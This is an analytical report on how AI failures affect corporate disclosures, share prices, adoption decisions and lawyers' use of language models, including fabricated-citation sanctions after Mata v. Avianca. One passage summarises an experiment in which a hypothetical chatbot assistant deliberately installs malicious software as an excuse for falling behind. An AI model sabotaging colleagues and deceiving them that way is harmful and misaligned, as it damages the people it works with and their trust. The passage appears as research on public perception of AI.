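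Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings both before and after the event. In half of those 1,901 cases, the company didn't mention the incident's type of risk in either filing. Disclosure was more common for system failures, which include false information, unreliable operation and security weaknesses. Companies mentioned the relevant risk in 67% of those 796 cases, and in most of them had already done so before the incident.

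That 67% measures general warnings, many of them very broad. When Microsoft's Bing Chat produced false statements in long conversations, the researchers counted the risk as disclosed because an earlier Microsoft filing had warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed". The category also extends well beyond language models. All 36 disclosed system failures from 2016 to 2019 involved the carmaker Tesla.

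Companies wrote about only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Another 23, or about 1%, led the company to revise its next filing to mention the technology, product or harm involved. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it usually left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about that risk.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They checked company filings from the 12 months after each of 307 incidents at 21 American companies. The companies described the specific incident in four cases, or 1.3%, and disclosed a related legal consequence in three more. These exceptions tended to be expensive or to involve courts and regulators. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-taxi business,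 Cruise, though neither case was a failure of a language model.

These results suggest that decision-makers could learn little about failures from companies' own filings. A manager who relied on them would have heard of about one in 58 of the matched incidents. The filings would also have given little sense of which companies had had trouble, because the warnings spread through the whole market at once. The share of companies that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of new types of warning followed a similar incident at the same company in the previous year.

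But the premise does not depend on filings, because managers can also hear of failures from journalists, courts, regulators or colleagues. The databases draw mainly on news reports, so most of the 1,901 incidents were already public when the companies failed to mention them. Managers are most likely to miss failures that never reached the press, and the study cannot count these because its incidents come from the same databases.

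Filings may be especially likely to miss risks at companies that use AI built by others. They already covered the relevant risk in 58% of incidents where the company had provided the AI system, but in only 24% of those where it had deployed someone else's. A bank considering a chatbot would probably learn more from another bank's experience than from a developer's general warning. Private companies are missing altogether, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, the owner of Google.

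### How an event study estimates the cost

A company's silence does not mean that a failure cost it nothing. Researchers usually estimate the cost with an event study, which compares a share's return around the news with the return they would have expected without it. The difference is the abnormal return. In the version that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

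Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both from about a year of earlier prices.

Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a newspaper reports that the company's chatbot misled customers, the market falls by 0.5% and the share by 2.1%. The expected return was 1.2 × (−0.5%) = −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −2.1% − (−0.6%) = −1.5%. If the abnormal return is +0.3% the next day, the cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.2%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $600 million.

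The calculation assumes that the news did not move the market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that AI news about one company can change the value of others, including those in the benchmark index. In the example, if the chatbot story had caused the market's entire fall, the proper comparison would be with a flat market. The first-day loss would then be 2.1%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the standard calculation gives.

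### What share prices show about AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the broadest event study of the subject, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. It found that the failures reduced the companies' value, and that the effect was stronger for small companies and in recent years. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by those of safety, privacy and fairness. Hallucinations are failures of accuracy, so this suggests that investors care about the kind of error language models are known for. But most of the failures probably came from other kinds of AI, because few businesses had used language models for more than two years when the study appeared in November 2024.

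*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a far larger effect among American banks and financial companies, with an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. That figure is too uncertain to apply to other firms. The study covered only five companies, so one very large loss can produce most of the average. If four companies had each lost 5% and the fifth 85%, the average loss would also be 21%. The companies with AI incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without them, and they may have been in trouble before the incidents.

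The loss may depend on what investors already expect. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. One explanation is that the warning had already lowered the price a little. Another is that the companies that disclose most are very large, and a chatbot's mistake is trivial compared with the revenue of a company like Alphabet. Eight companies account for 87% of the disclosed incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data.

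Research on cyber incidents gives a reason to doubt even the moderate estimates. Many event studies had concluded that these incidents reduce a company's value. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and at first found the same, with an average abnormal return of about −0.89% that appeared highly significant. After they corrected two statistical biases, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

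One bias arises because share prices swing more than usual around such news, in both directions. A researcher who judges the result by the share's movements in a quiet year will mistake some of that extra noise for an effect. The other arises because the affected companies are similar, so their shares tend to move together. Suppose 100 incidents produce an average loss of 0.9%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the results are independent, the standard error is 3 / √100 = 0.3 points, and the loss is three times that, which is strong evidence of an effect. If each pair of results has a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 2.4, to about 0.73 points. The loss is then only 1.2 times the standard error, well below the usual threshold of about two.

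The same problem could easily affect studies of AI failures. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, and most of them are technology companies whose shares often rise and fall together. A finding based on 120 failures may therefore contain much less independent information than one based on 120 unrelated failures.

The correction leaves the estimated average loss unchanged but widens the uncertainty around it, so it does not prove that the loss is zero. Even after the correction, data breaches cost companies 1.3% of their value on average, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at healthcare companies cost 5.2%. Accuracy failures may also have a real effect that an average over all AI incidents would obscure.

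Share prices also reflect only what investors know, and confidential data suggest that a bank can lose money through AI without any publicity. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) uses reports that 36 large American banking groups made to the Federal Reserve about losses from fraud, system failures and similar problems. Groups with one standard deviation more investment in AI had 24% higher losses per quarter, an increase of about $12 million for the median group. The extra losses came mainly from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures, and they were larger where risk management was weak. The paper measures investment by the share of employees with AI skills, so the result covers AI in general and does not isolate the cost of public mistakes.

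A visible failure probably costs the company involved something on average, but the evidence does not establish how much. A few failures have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. None of these figures measures whether other companies use less AI. If investors sold a retailer's shares after a chatbot scandal because they expected its customers to move to a competitor with a better chatbot, the share price would fall while chatbot use stayed the same. Durongkadej and colleagues did find that AI incidents lowered share prices across the financial industry, but only by 0.13% over three days, and a small fall in a bank's share price does not mean the bank has changed its plans for AI.

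## How a failure elsewhere enters a company's decision

A manager who reads about another company's AI failure has to work out what it implies for particular tasks at their own company. The same news can justify stopping one use of a model, adding human review to another and leaving the rest unchanged.

### A rule for a single task

Suppose a model saves a company b dollars each time it does a task. It makes an error with probability p, and each error costs L dollars, so the expected loss per task is pL. Using the model without review is worthwhile if b is greater than pL. Review costs r dollars per task and catches a share c of the errors, which leaves only the missed errors to pay for. The value of each task is then

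b − pL without review, and

b − r − (1 − c)pL with review.

The company chooses whichever is larger, or stops using the model for that task if both are negative.

For example, a company might gain $4 per task from using a model and pay $2 per task for a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. It is considering the model for internal meeting notes, where an error costs $10; replies to customers, where an error costs $100; and supplier payments, where an error costs $1,000. The manager at first expects errors in 2% of tasks, but raises that estimate to 5% after news of a failure elsewhere.

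| Use | Loss per error | Value at 2%, without / with review | Value at 5%, without / with review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | $10 | $3.80 / $1.98 | $3.50 / $1.95 | None |
| Customer replies | $100 | $2.00 / $1.80 | −$1.00 / $1.50 | Company adds review |
| Supplier payments | $1,000 | −$16.00 / $0.00 | −$46.00 / −$3.00 | Company stops |

With these costs, review is worth adding once the expected loss per task exceeds $2.22 (r / c), and even reviewed use stops being worthwhile above $20. At p = 2%, using the model for supplier payments just breaks even with review and loses money without it, so any bad news would end that use. Customer replies are also close to a threshold, because the company should add review once p passes 2.2%. For meeting notes, p would have to pass 22%.

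The company's reach has not changed. Its depth has fallen only slightly because it no longer uses the model for payments, and it delegates less because an employee now approves each customer reply. If most companies have many low-risk uses and a few risky ones, visible failures should affect delegation well before they affect reach.

News can also change the other numbers in the rule. A court ruling that makes companies pay for a chatbot's mistakes raises L. If the cost of a wrong customer reply rises from $100 to $250 while p stays at 2%, the expected loss per reply is $5, the same as if p had risen to 5% with the cost still at $100. News of an error that a human reviewer missed lowers c. If the error rate is 5% and reviewers catch only half the errors, customer replies lose money even with review (4 − 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −$0.50). L is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate, since studies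 of share prices leave the cost of a public failure so uncertain.

This form of the rule treats the alternative to the model as error-free. Suppose employees who handle supplier payments themselves make the same $1,000 mistake in 1% of cases. Going back to them would cost an expected $10 per payment, compared with $3 for the reviewed model even at the higher error rate, so the company should keep the model. A manager who looks only at the model's errors would wrongly drop it, and experiments suggest that people often make this kind of misjudgment.

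### What people do after they see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They had to use information such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had done relative to their classmates. The researchers had built a model that used the same information. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

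The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in the model was 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Two larger studies repeated the test with a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. The model missed the right rank by about four places on average and the participants by about eight. Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both kinds of forecast, 610 saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

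Dietvorst and colleagues call this tendency algorithm aversion, though a majority of people can still choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the largest study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Part of the lost confidence was also justified. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15, which was closer but still far too high. Their mistake was judging the model's errors more harshly than their own. A company that expected near-perfect answers from a language model may likewise become more realistic after a failure but still make a worse decision if it ignores how often its employees make mistakes.

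Managers may be less averse to algorithms than the participants were, because they usually decide about work that other people do. Participants chose the model more often in the study where the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that would replace their own judgment, though they caution against comparing separate experiments. If so, employees who use a tool would react more strongly to its errors than the executive who bought it.

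In a later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) again had participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake. Participants were willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that companies may respond to a language model's errors by letting staff edit its output rather than by dropping the tool.

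These experiments resemble a company's own pilot test more than a news story. Participants watched 10 or 15 forecasts by the model they were about to choose or reject, while a manager who reads about a failure elsewhere sees one error, by another company's system. The statistical models also produced a number that participants could check against the right answer, whereas a language model writes text, and its user may not notice an error for months. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people turn away from a model after seeing its errors themselves than that news of distant errors changes purchases.

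Recent research with language models has mostly addressed different questions. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested language models for algorithm aversion. Eight models rated their trust in human experts and algorithms, then chose between predictions from each. Their biases were inconsistent, so a manager who asks a chatbot whether to rely on an automated system may get an answer that depends on how the question is worded. But the main results come from models available in mid-2024 and do not show how managers react to errors.

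*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* surveyed 960 Americans and found that they were widely aware of hallucinations but often unaware of faults that begin earlier, such as developers' poor choices about which data to collect. Managers could therefore learn more from an unfamiliar kind of failure, or from a familiar one that was unexpectedly expensive, than from another hallucination.

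### When one system's failure counts against another

A failure elsewhere affects a company's decision only if the manager thinks it is evidence about the system their own company uses. According to Wang and Laufer, a crisis spreads only if people see it as a sign of a shared fault and readily connect the two organisations, for instance because they are in the same industry or country or both advertise their use of AI. British universities met both conditions in 2023, when their software for detecting AI-written essays wrongly flagged some students' work and doubts spread to universities that used other detection tools.

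Wang and Laufer argue from cases like this one and do not measure how often a crisis spreads. One of their cases is also doubtful, because they write that an accident involving a Cruise driverless car lowered the share prices of its competitors Waymo and Zoox, but neither company had listed shares of its own.

Experiments give firmer evidence that people put AI systems into one broad group. According to Longoni and colleagues, people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's because they believe AI systems are much alike while people differ. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested how broad the group is. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant disrupted colleagues' work by deliberately installing malicious software as an excuse for falling behind.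 Participants who read that version thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind. Their opinion of those other assistants fell by about the same amount for chatbots and people.

In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was given a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general or humans in general. One AI's bad behaviour still made them think worse of all AIs, but this time one person's bad behaviour did not make them think worse of all humans. If managers think in the same way, a customer chatbot's failure could make them think worse of an unrelated tool for drafting reports. But the assistant in these experiments caused harm on purpose, and an unintentional mistake about a refund may have less effect on opinions of other AI tools. The participants were also members of the public who had no purchase to decide on.

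Manoli and colleagues cite other studies in which people blamed the firms that used service robots more than the robots themselves for mistakes. A manager who concludes that a competitor was careless has little reason to change their own plans. Companies encourage that conclusion when they can. After a 2020 data breach at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, Bank of America announced that it had never been a client. Wang and Laufer recommend that companies respond this way, by explaining how their systems, safety checks or human oversight differ from those that failed.

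### Whether managers have reason to generalise

Managers can have good reasons to group AI systems together, though people may also do so out of habit. Many business products run on a model from one of a few developers, so two seemingly unrelated suppliers may sell the same model with different instructions and documents added. An error in the model itself could then occur in both products. There is also a reason to generalise between developers. Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because the way developers train and test them rewards guessing. If this is right, buying from another developer will not remove the problem.

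How much a manager should generalise from another company's failure depends on what caused it. Suppose a manager with up-to-date refund documents expects a chatbot to give seriously wrong answers in 2% of conversations, then reads a news report suggesting that a retailer's similar chatbot, which uses the same model, does so in 12%. If the model caused the whole difference, the manager's estimate should rise to 12%. If the model caused a fifth of the difference and the retailer's outdated refund documents caused the rest, the estimate should rise only to 4%. If the documents were the sole cause, it should stay at 2%. News reports often don't give enough detail to tell these cases apart, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the story appears.

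One failure also reveals little about how often a model fails. Even a chatbot with a very low error rate makes thousands of serious errors if it handles tens of millions of conversations, and any of these could become a headline. A manager should expect another headline whether the true rate is 0.05% or 0.1%. The headline is better evidence that a certain kind of error can happen and of what it costs. Managers therefore have good reason to believe that their own system can fail in the same way, but much less reason to raise their estimate of p from 2% to 5%.

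### What firms do when they learn about their rivals

The best evidence on how information about other companies changes AI plans is still an experiment with about 3,300 European firms by Baumann and colleagues at the European Central Bank and several universities. They ran it as part of a regular survey of firms' access to finance in the last quarter of 2025. Senior executives answered for their firms, mostly by telephone. The firms were in construction, industry, trade and services, and more than half had fewer than 15 employees.

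Each executive first estimated what percentage of firms in their own country, sector and size class had invested in AI by June 2025. They then gave the same estimate for Germany, France and Italy together. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the firms the actual figures. All the firms then predicted how many of these competitors would invest in AI over the next 12 months, and said what share of their own investment they expected to spend on AI.

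The "actual" figures came from an earlier round of the survey, whose firms the researchers divided into 96 groups by country, sector and size. The groups averaged 56 firms, but one had only three, so some executives received an imprecise figure.

Firms thought about 16% of their domestic competitors had invested in AI, which was 14 percentage points too low on average. They also underestimated investment in the three large countries by 7 points. Firms that received the figures predicted that 27.9% of domestic competitors would invest in the coming year, compared with 23.6% among the other firms. The share of investment that firms themselves planned to put into AI rose from 8.33% to 10.13%, and it rose most among those that had most underestimated how many competitors had invested. This makes it unlikely that firms raised their plans merely because the interviewer had talked about AI.

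The researchers estimated the weight firms gave to the new information by comparing the change in their predictions with the size of their original mistake. For each point by which a firm had underestimated the share of its domestic competitors that had already invested, the information raised its prediction by 0.26 points. The calculation also has to account for how strongly firms' predictions depend on their view of the present. A firm whose estimate of the current share was one point higher predicted only 0.75 points more for the coming year. Dividing 0.26 by 0.75 gives a weight of about 0.35. An earlier Italian experiment on AI and robotics found a weight of 0.26.

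If managers gave news of a failure the same weight (0.35), they would move their estimate of the error rate 35% of the way toward the rate the news implied. A manager who expected errors in 2% of tasks would then move to 5% only if the news implied a rate of about 10.6% (2 + 0.35 × 8.6 ≈ 5). News implying a rate of only about 2.6% would raise the estimate past 2.2%, the rate at which customer replies need review.

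Baumann and colleagues then estimated how much a firm's own plans depend on what it expects competitors to do. They used only the changes in expectations caused by their random assignment, because firms that expect everyone to invest may be enthusiastic about AI for other reasons, which would distort a simple comparison of optimistic and pessimistic firms. In their example, two firms both underestimate competitors by 10 points. If the information raises one firm's expectation by 8 points and its planned AI share by 6, the response is 6 / 8, or 0.75 points of planned share for each point of expectation.

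Across the whole sample, the response to domestic competitors was 0.57 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.90. The response to competitors in the three large countries was −0.22 points, not significantly different from zero. Together these estimates imply an overall result of about 1.7 points (0.57 × 4.3 − 0.22 × 3.3), close to the observed 1.8.

The experiment is better evidence about how deeply firms adopt AI and how much they spend on it than about whether they invest at all. About three-quarters of firms that received no information already planned to spend something on AI. The information had no significant effect on whether a firm planned to invest, and the estimate for firms that did not yet use AI was too imprecise to be useful. Executives also gave these plans minutes after hearing the figures, and the researchers did not check what the firms later spent.

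### Competition and learning

A firm may follow its competitors into AI because it fears falling behind, or because it takes their investment as a sign that AI is worth more than it had thought. A failure would affect these two motives differently. If a competitor's chatbot misleads customers, the firm may learn that chatbots are riskier than it believed, but it will feel less pressure to keep up only if it also expects competitors to hold back.

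Baumann and colleagues looked for signs of competition by comparing groups of firms. A monopolist could still learn from firms elsewhere but would have no rivals to fear, so a stronger response in more competitive markets would suggest that competition matters. The response was 0.80 points in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, and 0.84 among firms with low sales and 0.43 among those with high sales. These figures fit the competition explanation, but the estimates for less concentrated markets and firms with low sales are imprecise. The gap between firms with low and high sales is smaller than its standard error of about 0.44 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

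The Italian experiment also suggests that firms react to falling behind. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*, factories began or upgraded their own use of robots when they discovered that competitors were ahead. But the factories could also have concluded from their competitors' lead that robots are profitable, so this result does not separate the two explanations either.

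A minority of firms in the European experiment had overestimated their domestic competitors, so the figures were discouraging news for them. UCLA Anderson Review says these firms generally did not change their plans, but the paper reports that the information lowered their planned AI share. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring the effect of bad news. Suppose a widely reported failure leads a firm to expect that five percentage points fewer of its competitors will invest. If firms respond to falling expectations as they do to rising ones, it would cut its planned AI share by 0.57 × 5, or about 2.9 points, which is a third of the average plan. If competitors carry on as before, this effect disappears, and the failure influences the firm only through what it learns about risk.

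### An experiment on failure

Baumann and colleagues tested how firms respond to news of adoption. They told no firm about an error, so the experiment cannot show whether news of failures slows investment. Executives might give a vivid story of failure more weight than a percentage, or they might dismiss it as another company's carelessness.

Researchers could reuse most of the design to find out. They would first ask managers how often they expect serious errors in each of their main uses of AI, what an error would cost, and whether an employee reviews the output. They would then randomly assign the managers to four groups. The first would receive no news, and the second would read a true report of an AI failure at a similar company in the same country. The third would read about an employee who made the same mistake, because any story about an expensive error might make managers more cautious.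 The fourth would read the AI report and also learn how many of their competitors are investing in AI, which would show how far competition offsets the report's effect.

Half of the AI reports could name the developer of the model that failed. If managers who buy from that developer reacted more strongly than those who buy from another, they would be generalising because of a shared model. If both groups reacted equally, they would be treating all AI as one category.

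Afterwards the managers would answer the same questions again and state their spending plans. If the decision rule is right, they would leave low-risk uses alone and add review to some of the riskier ones. Six and twelve months later, the researchers would compare those answers with billing records and with the permissions each company gives its software. Such a study would have to be large. Baumann and colleagues had about 1,650 firms in each group and found an effect of 1.8 points. Measuring an effect half that size with the same relative precision would require about 6,600 firms per group, four times as many. The researchers would also have to choose failures that few managers had heard of, because a famous one would already have influenced the group that received no news.

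## Fabricated citations in court filings and consulting reports

If news of real failures discourages any professionals from using language models, it should discourage lawyers. When a lawyer cites invented cases, the other side has a strong incentive to look them up, and the judge usually describes the error in a public opinion that names the lawyer. Other lawyers read these opinions as part of their job. The court can also fine or suspend the lawyer who cited the cases.

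### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. The judge described what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023).

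Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide supporting cases, then to provide more. It produced excerpts from decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

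Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed more text from ChatGPT. One of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a passenger denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the answer that it "does indeed exist". He did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished.

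In June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them send his opinion to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. A lawyer who read the opinion carefully would have learned to check citations rather than to avoid ChatGPT. Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for help. He faulted the lawyers for vouching for cases they had not read and then standing by them for weeks, and he wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

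Many lawyers evidently did not learn even that. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity to "inoculate" them against the same mistake, and calls that assumption naive.

### The count since then

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits fabrications that nobody noticed. The database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

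Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, provides the most recent split by party, based on a copy of the database it downloaded on 12 October. Of 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of the jump in 2025 reflects better record-keeping, because Charlotin started the database that April and had to find the older cases afterwards.

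The count began to fall in 2026. Charlotin's database lists 462 cases worldwide from the first quarter, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. He largely credits better models for the decline. The latest figures will probably rise somewhat as he finds more cases. Of the 150 entries added between 10 October and 23 November, at most 117 can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 are from earlier periods.

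Some courts have punished lawyers far more heavily than Castel did. The largest payment in an American lawyer's case is $110,204, in an Oregon dispute. The court found that counsel had deleted the fake cases but left the claims they were meant to support. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a case in Alabama where a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a six-month suspension in June 2026. The Canadian record is $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

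Most lawyers face much lighter penalties. Vaquill found a payment in only 158 of the 587 cases, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a dissenting judge objected to an "astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that courts imposed fines or costs in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 cases in 2026 up to late July (9%). Langham sees a continuing crackdown even though this share fell. Some of the 2026 penalties may still have been pending.

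Self-represented litigants are a rough comparison group for lawyers. Courts can make them pay, in one case more than $66,000, but they have no licence to lose, and judges in New York State have not been imposing large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers' AI Mistakes* (2026). If fear of punishment were making lawyers more careful, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen. By Langham's count it barely changed, from 40% in 2025 (208 of 524) to 38% in 2026 (256 of 668). But if lawyers took up AI faster than self-represented litigants did, a constant share would hide an improvement in lawyers' care.

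### Lawyers' use of AI over the same years

While the cases accumulated, lawyers adopted AI quickly. The table shows six surveys that asked about use in more than one year.

| Survey | Latest respondents | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | 512 US lawyers in private practice | 11% (2023), 30% (2024) |
| Law360 | US lawyers | 35% (2024), 54% (2025) |
| 8am | More than 1,300 US legal professionals | 27% (2023), 31% (2024), nearly 70% (2025) |
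| State Bar of Texas | Texas lawyers | 30% (2024), 62% (2026) |
| LexisNexis, UK | 543 legal professionals | 11% (2023), 41% (2024), 61% (2025), 94% (2026) |
| LexisNexis, mainland China | 411 legal professionals | 66% (2024), 88% (2025), 99% (2026) |

The surveys asked different questions. LawNext's *ABA tech survey finds growing adoption of AI in legal practice* (2025) criticizes the American Bar Association for never defining "artificial intelligence". Law360 (2025) counted anyone who used generative AI for at least one purpose. According to ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training*, the software company 8am asked whether people personally used general-purpose tools at work. The other figures come from the State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), Hilborne's *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*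 (2026), and Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026).

The reported levels of AI use are probably too high, because LexisNexis sells legal AI and lawyers who are interested in the subject are more likely to answer a survey about it. The upward trend is harder to dismiss, since it appears in every survey, including one run by a state bar, which doesn't sell legal AI. Lawyers are also using the tools more often. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), the share of law-firm lawyers who used AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year.

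Law firms have also extended AI to more of their work. Blake (2026) reports in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* that 28% of American firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%.

Lawyers adopted AI even as more of them worried about its errors. In the American Bar Association's survey, the share who named accuracy as a concern rose from 58% in 2023 to 75% in 2024, while use nearly tripled. In the UK, concern about "inaccurate or fabricated" information rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026. Since 94% of the British respondents used AI, at least 77% both used it and worried about its accuracy (94 + 83 − 100).

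It is less clear how worried respondents were, because the answers depend heavily on how the question was worded. British respondents could name several concerns, but when LexisNexis asked Australian lawyers for their biggest concern, only 39% chose inaccurate or fabricated output, according to its *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026). In 8am's survey, the top concern was data security, according to the D.C. Bar.

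Lawyers heard about the failures and took the risk seriously, but most started using AI anyway. The most likely reason is competition, which Baumann and colleagues also found to be the reason among European firms. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), which surveyed more than 700 lawyers, reports that competition is the main reason law firms adopt AI.

### Verification rules and specialised tools

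Courts have mostly responded by insisting that filers check their citations. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports it or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. Castel applied that rule in *Mata*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it. One state has changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

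Professional bodies have taken a similar approach. In 2024 the American Bar Association told managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI and said the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority issued a warning notice in summer 2026, after 42 reports of possible misuse in a year (Local Government Lawyer, *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals*, 2026).

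Like the company in the earlier example about customer replies, lawyers have good reason to add checks instead of giving up language models. Citing an invented case can cost a lawyer thousands of dollars, but checking whether a case exists is cheap because courts publish their decisions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for doing this.

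Firms' policies have spread unevenly. Blake reports that 95% of firms with at least 150 lawyers have clear rules on AI in client work, compared with 26% of lawyers who practise alone. Having a policy does not guarantee that lawyers follow it. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed fabricated quotations. The firm had trained more than 200 employees. After someone pointed out the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

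The cases in that brief were real, so checking that they existed would not have caught the error. Specialised research tools search a collection of real decisions, then give the relevant text to a language model to write from. This makes invented cases less likely, but the model can still misdescribe a real one. According to UNC Law Library, an early test published by Magesh and colleagues in 2025 found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind.

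Those rates describe products built on older models. More recent evidence gives no rate, but it shows that the problem persists. In April 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, dealt with a faulty brief whose author had used CoCounsel, a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the American lawyers' cases, and in roughly 30 to 40 of those it was a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many sound briefs lawyers wrote with the same products. Charlotin's count fell by 19% from the first to the third quarter of 2026, while use was probably still rising. This suggests that error rates have come down, although the count covers only the errors that courts noticed.

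In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, 81% of the British lawyers surveyed said they were more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, up from 65% at the start of 2024. LexisNexis sells such a tool, so it has an interest in that answer. Still, the preference is more consistent with lawyers switching to safer products than with lawyers giving up AI.

### Lawyers who may have been put off

The failures could have slowed adoption even though use rose. Some lawyers might have started using language models in 2023 if they had never heard of *Mata*, but no survey measures this kind of delay.

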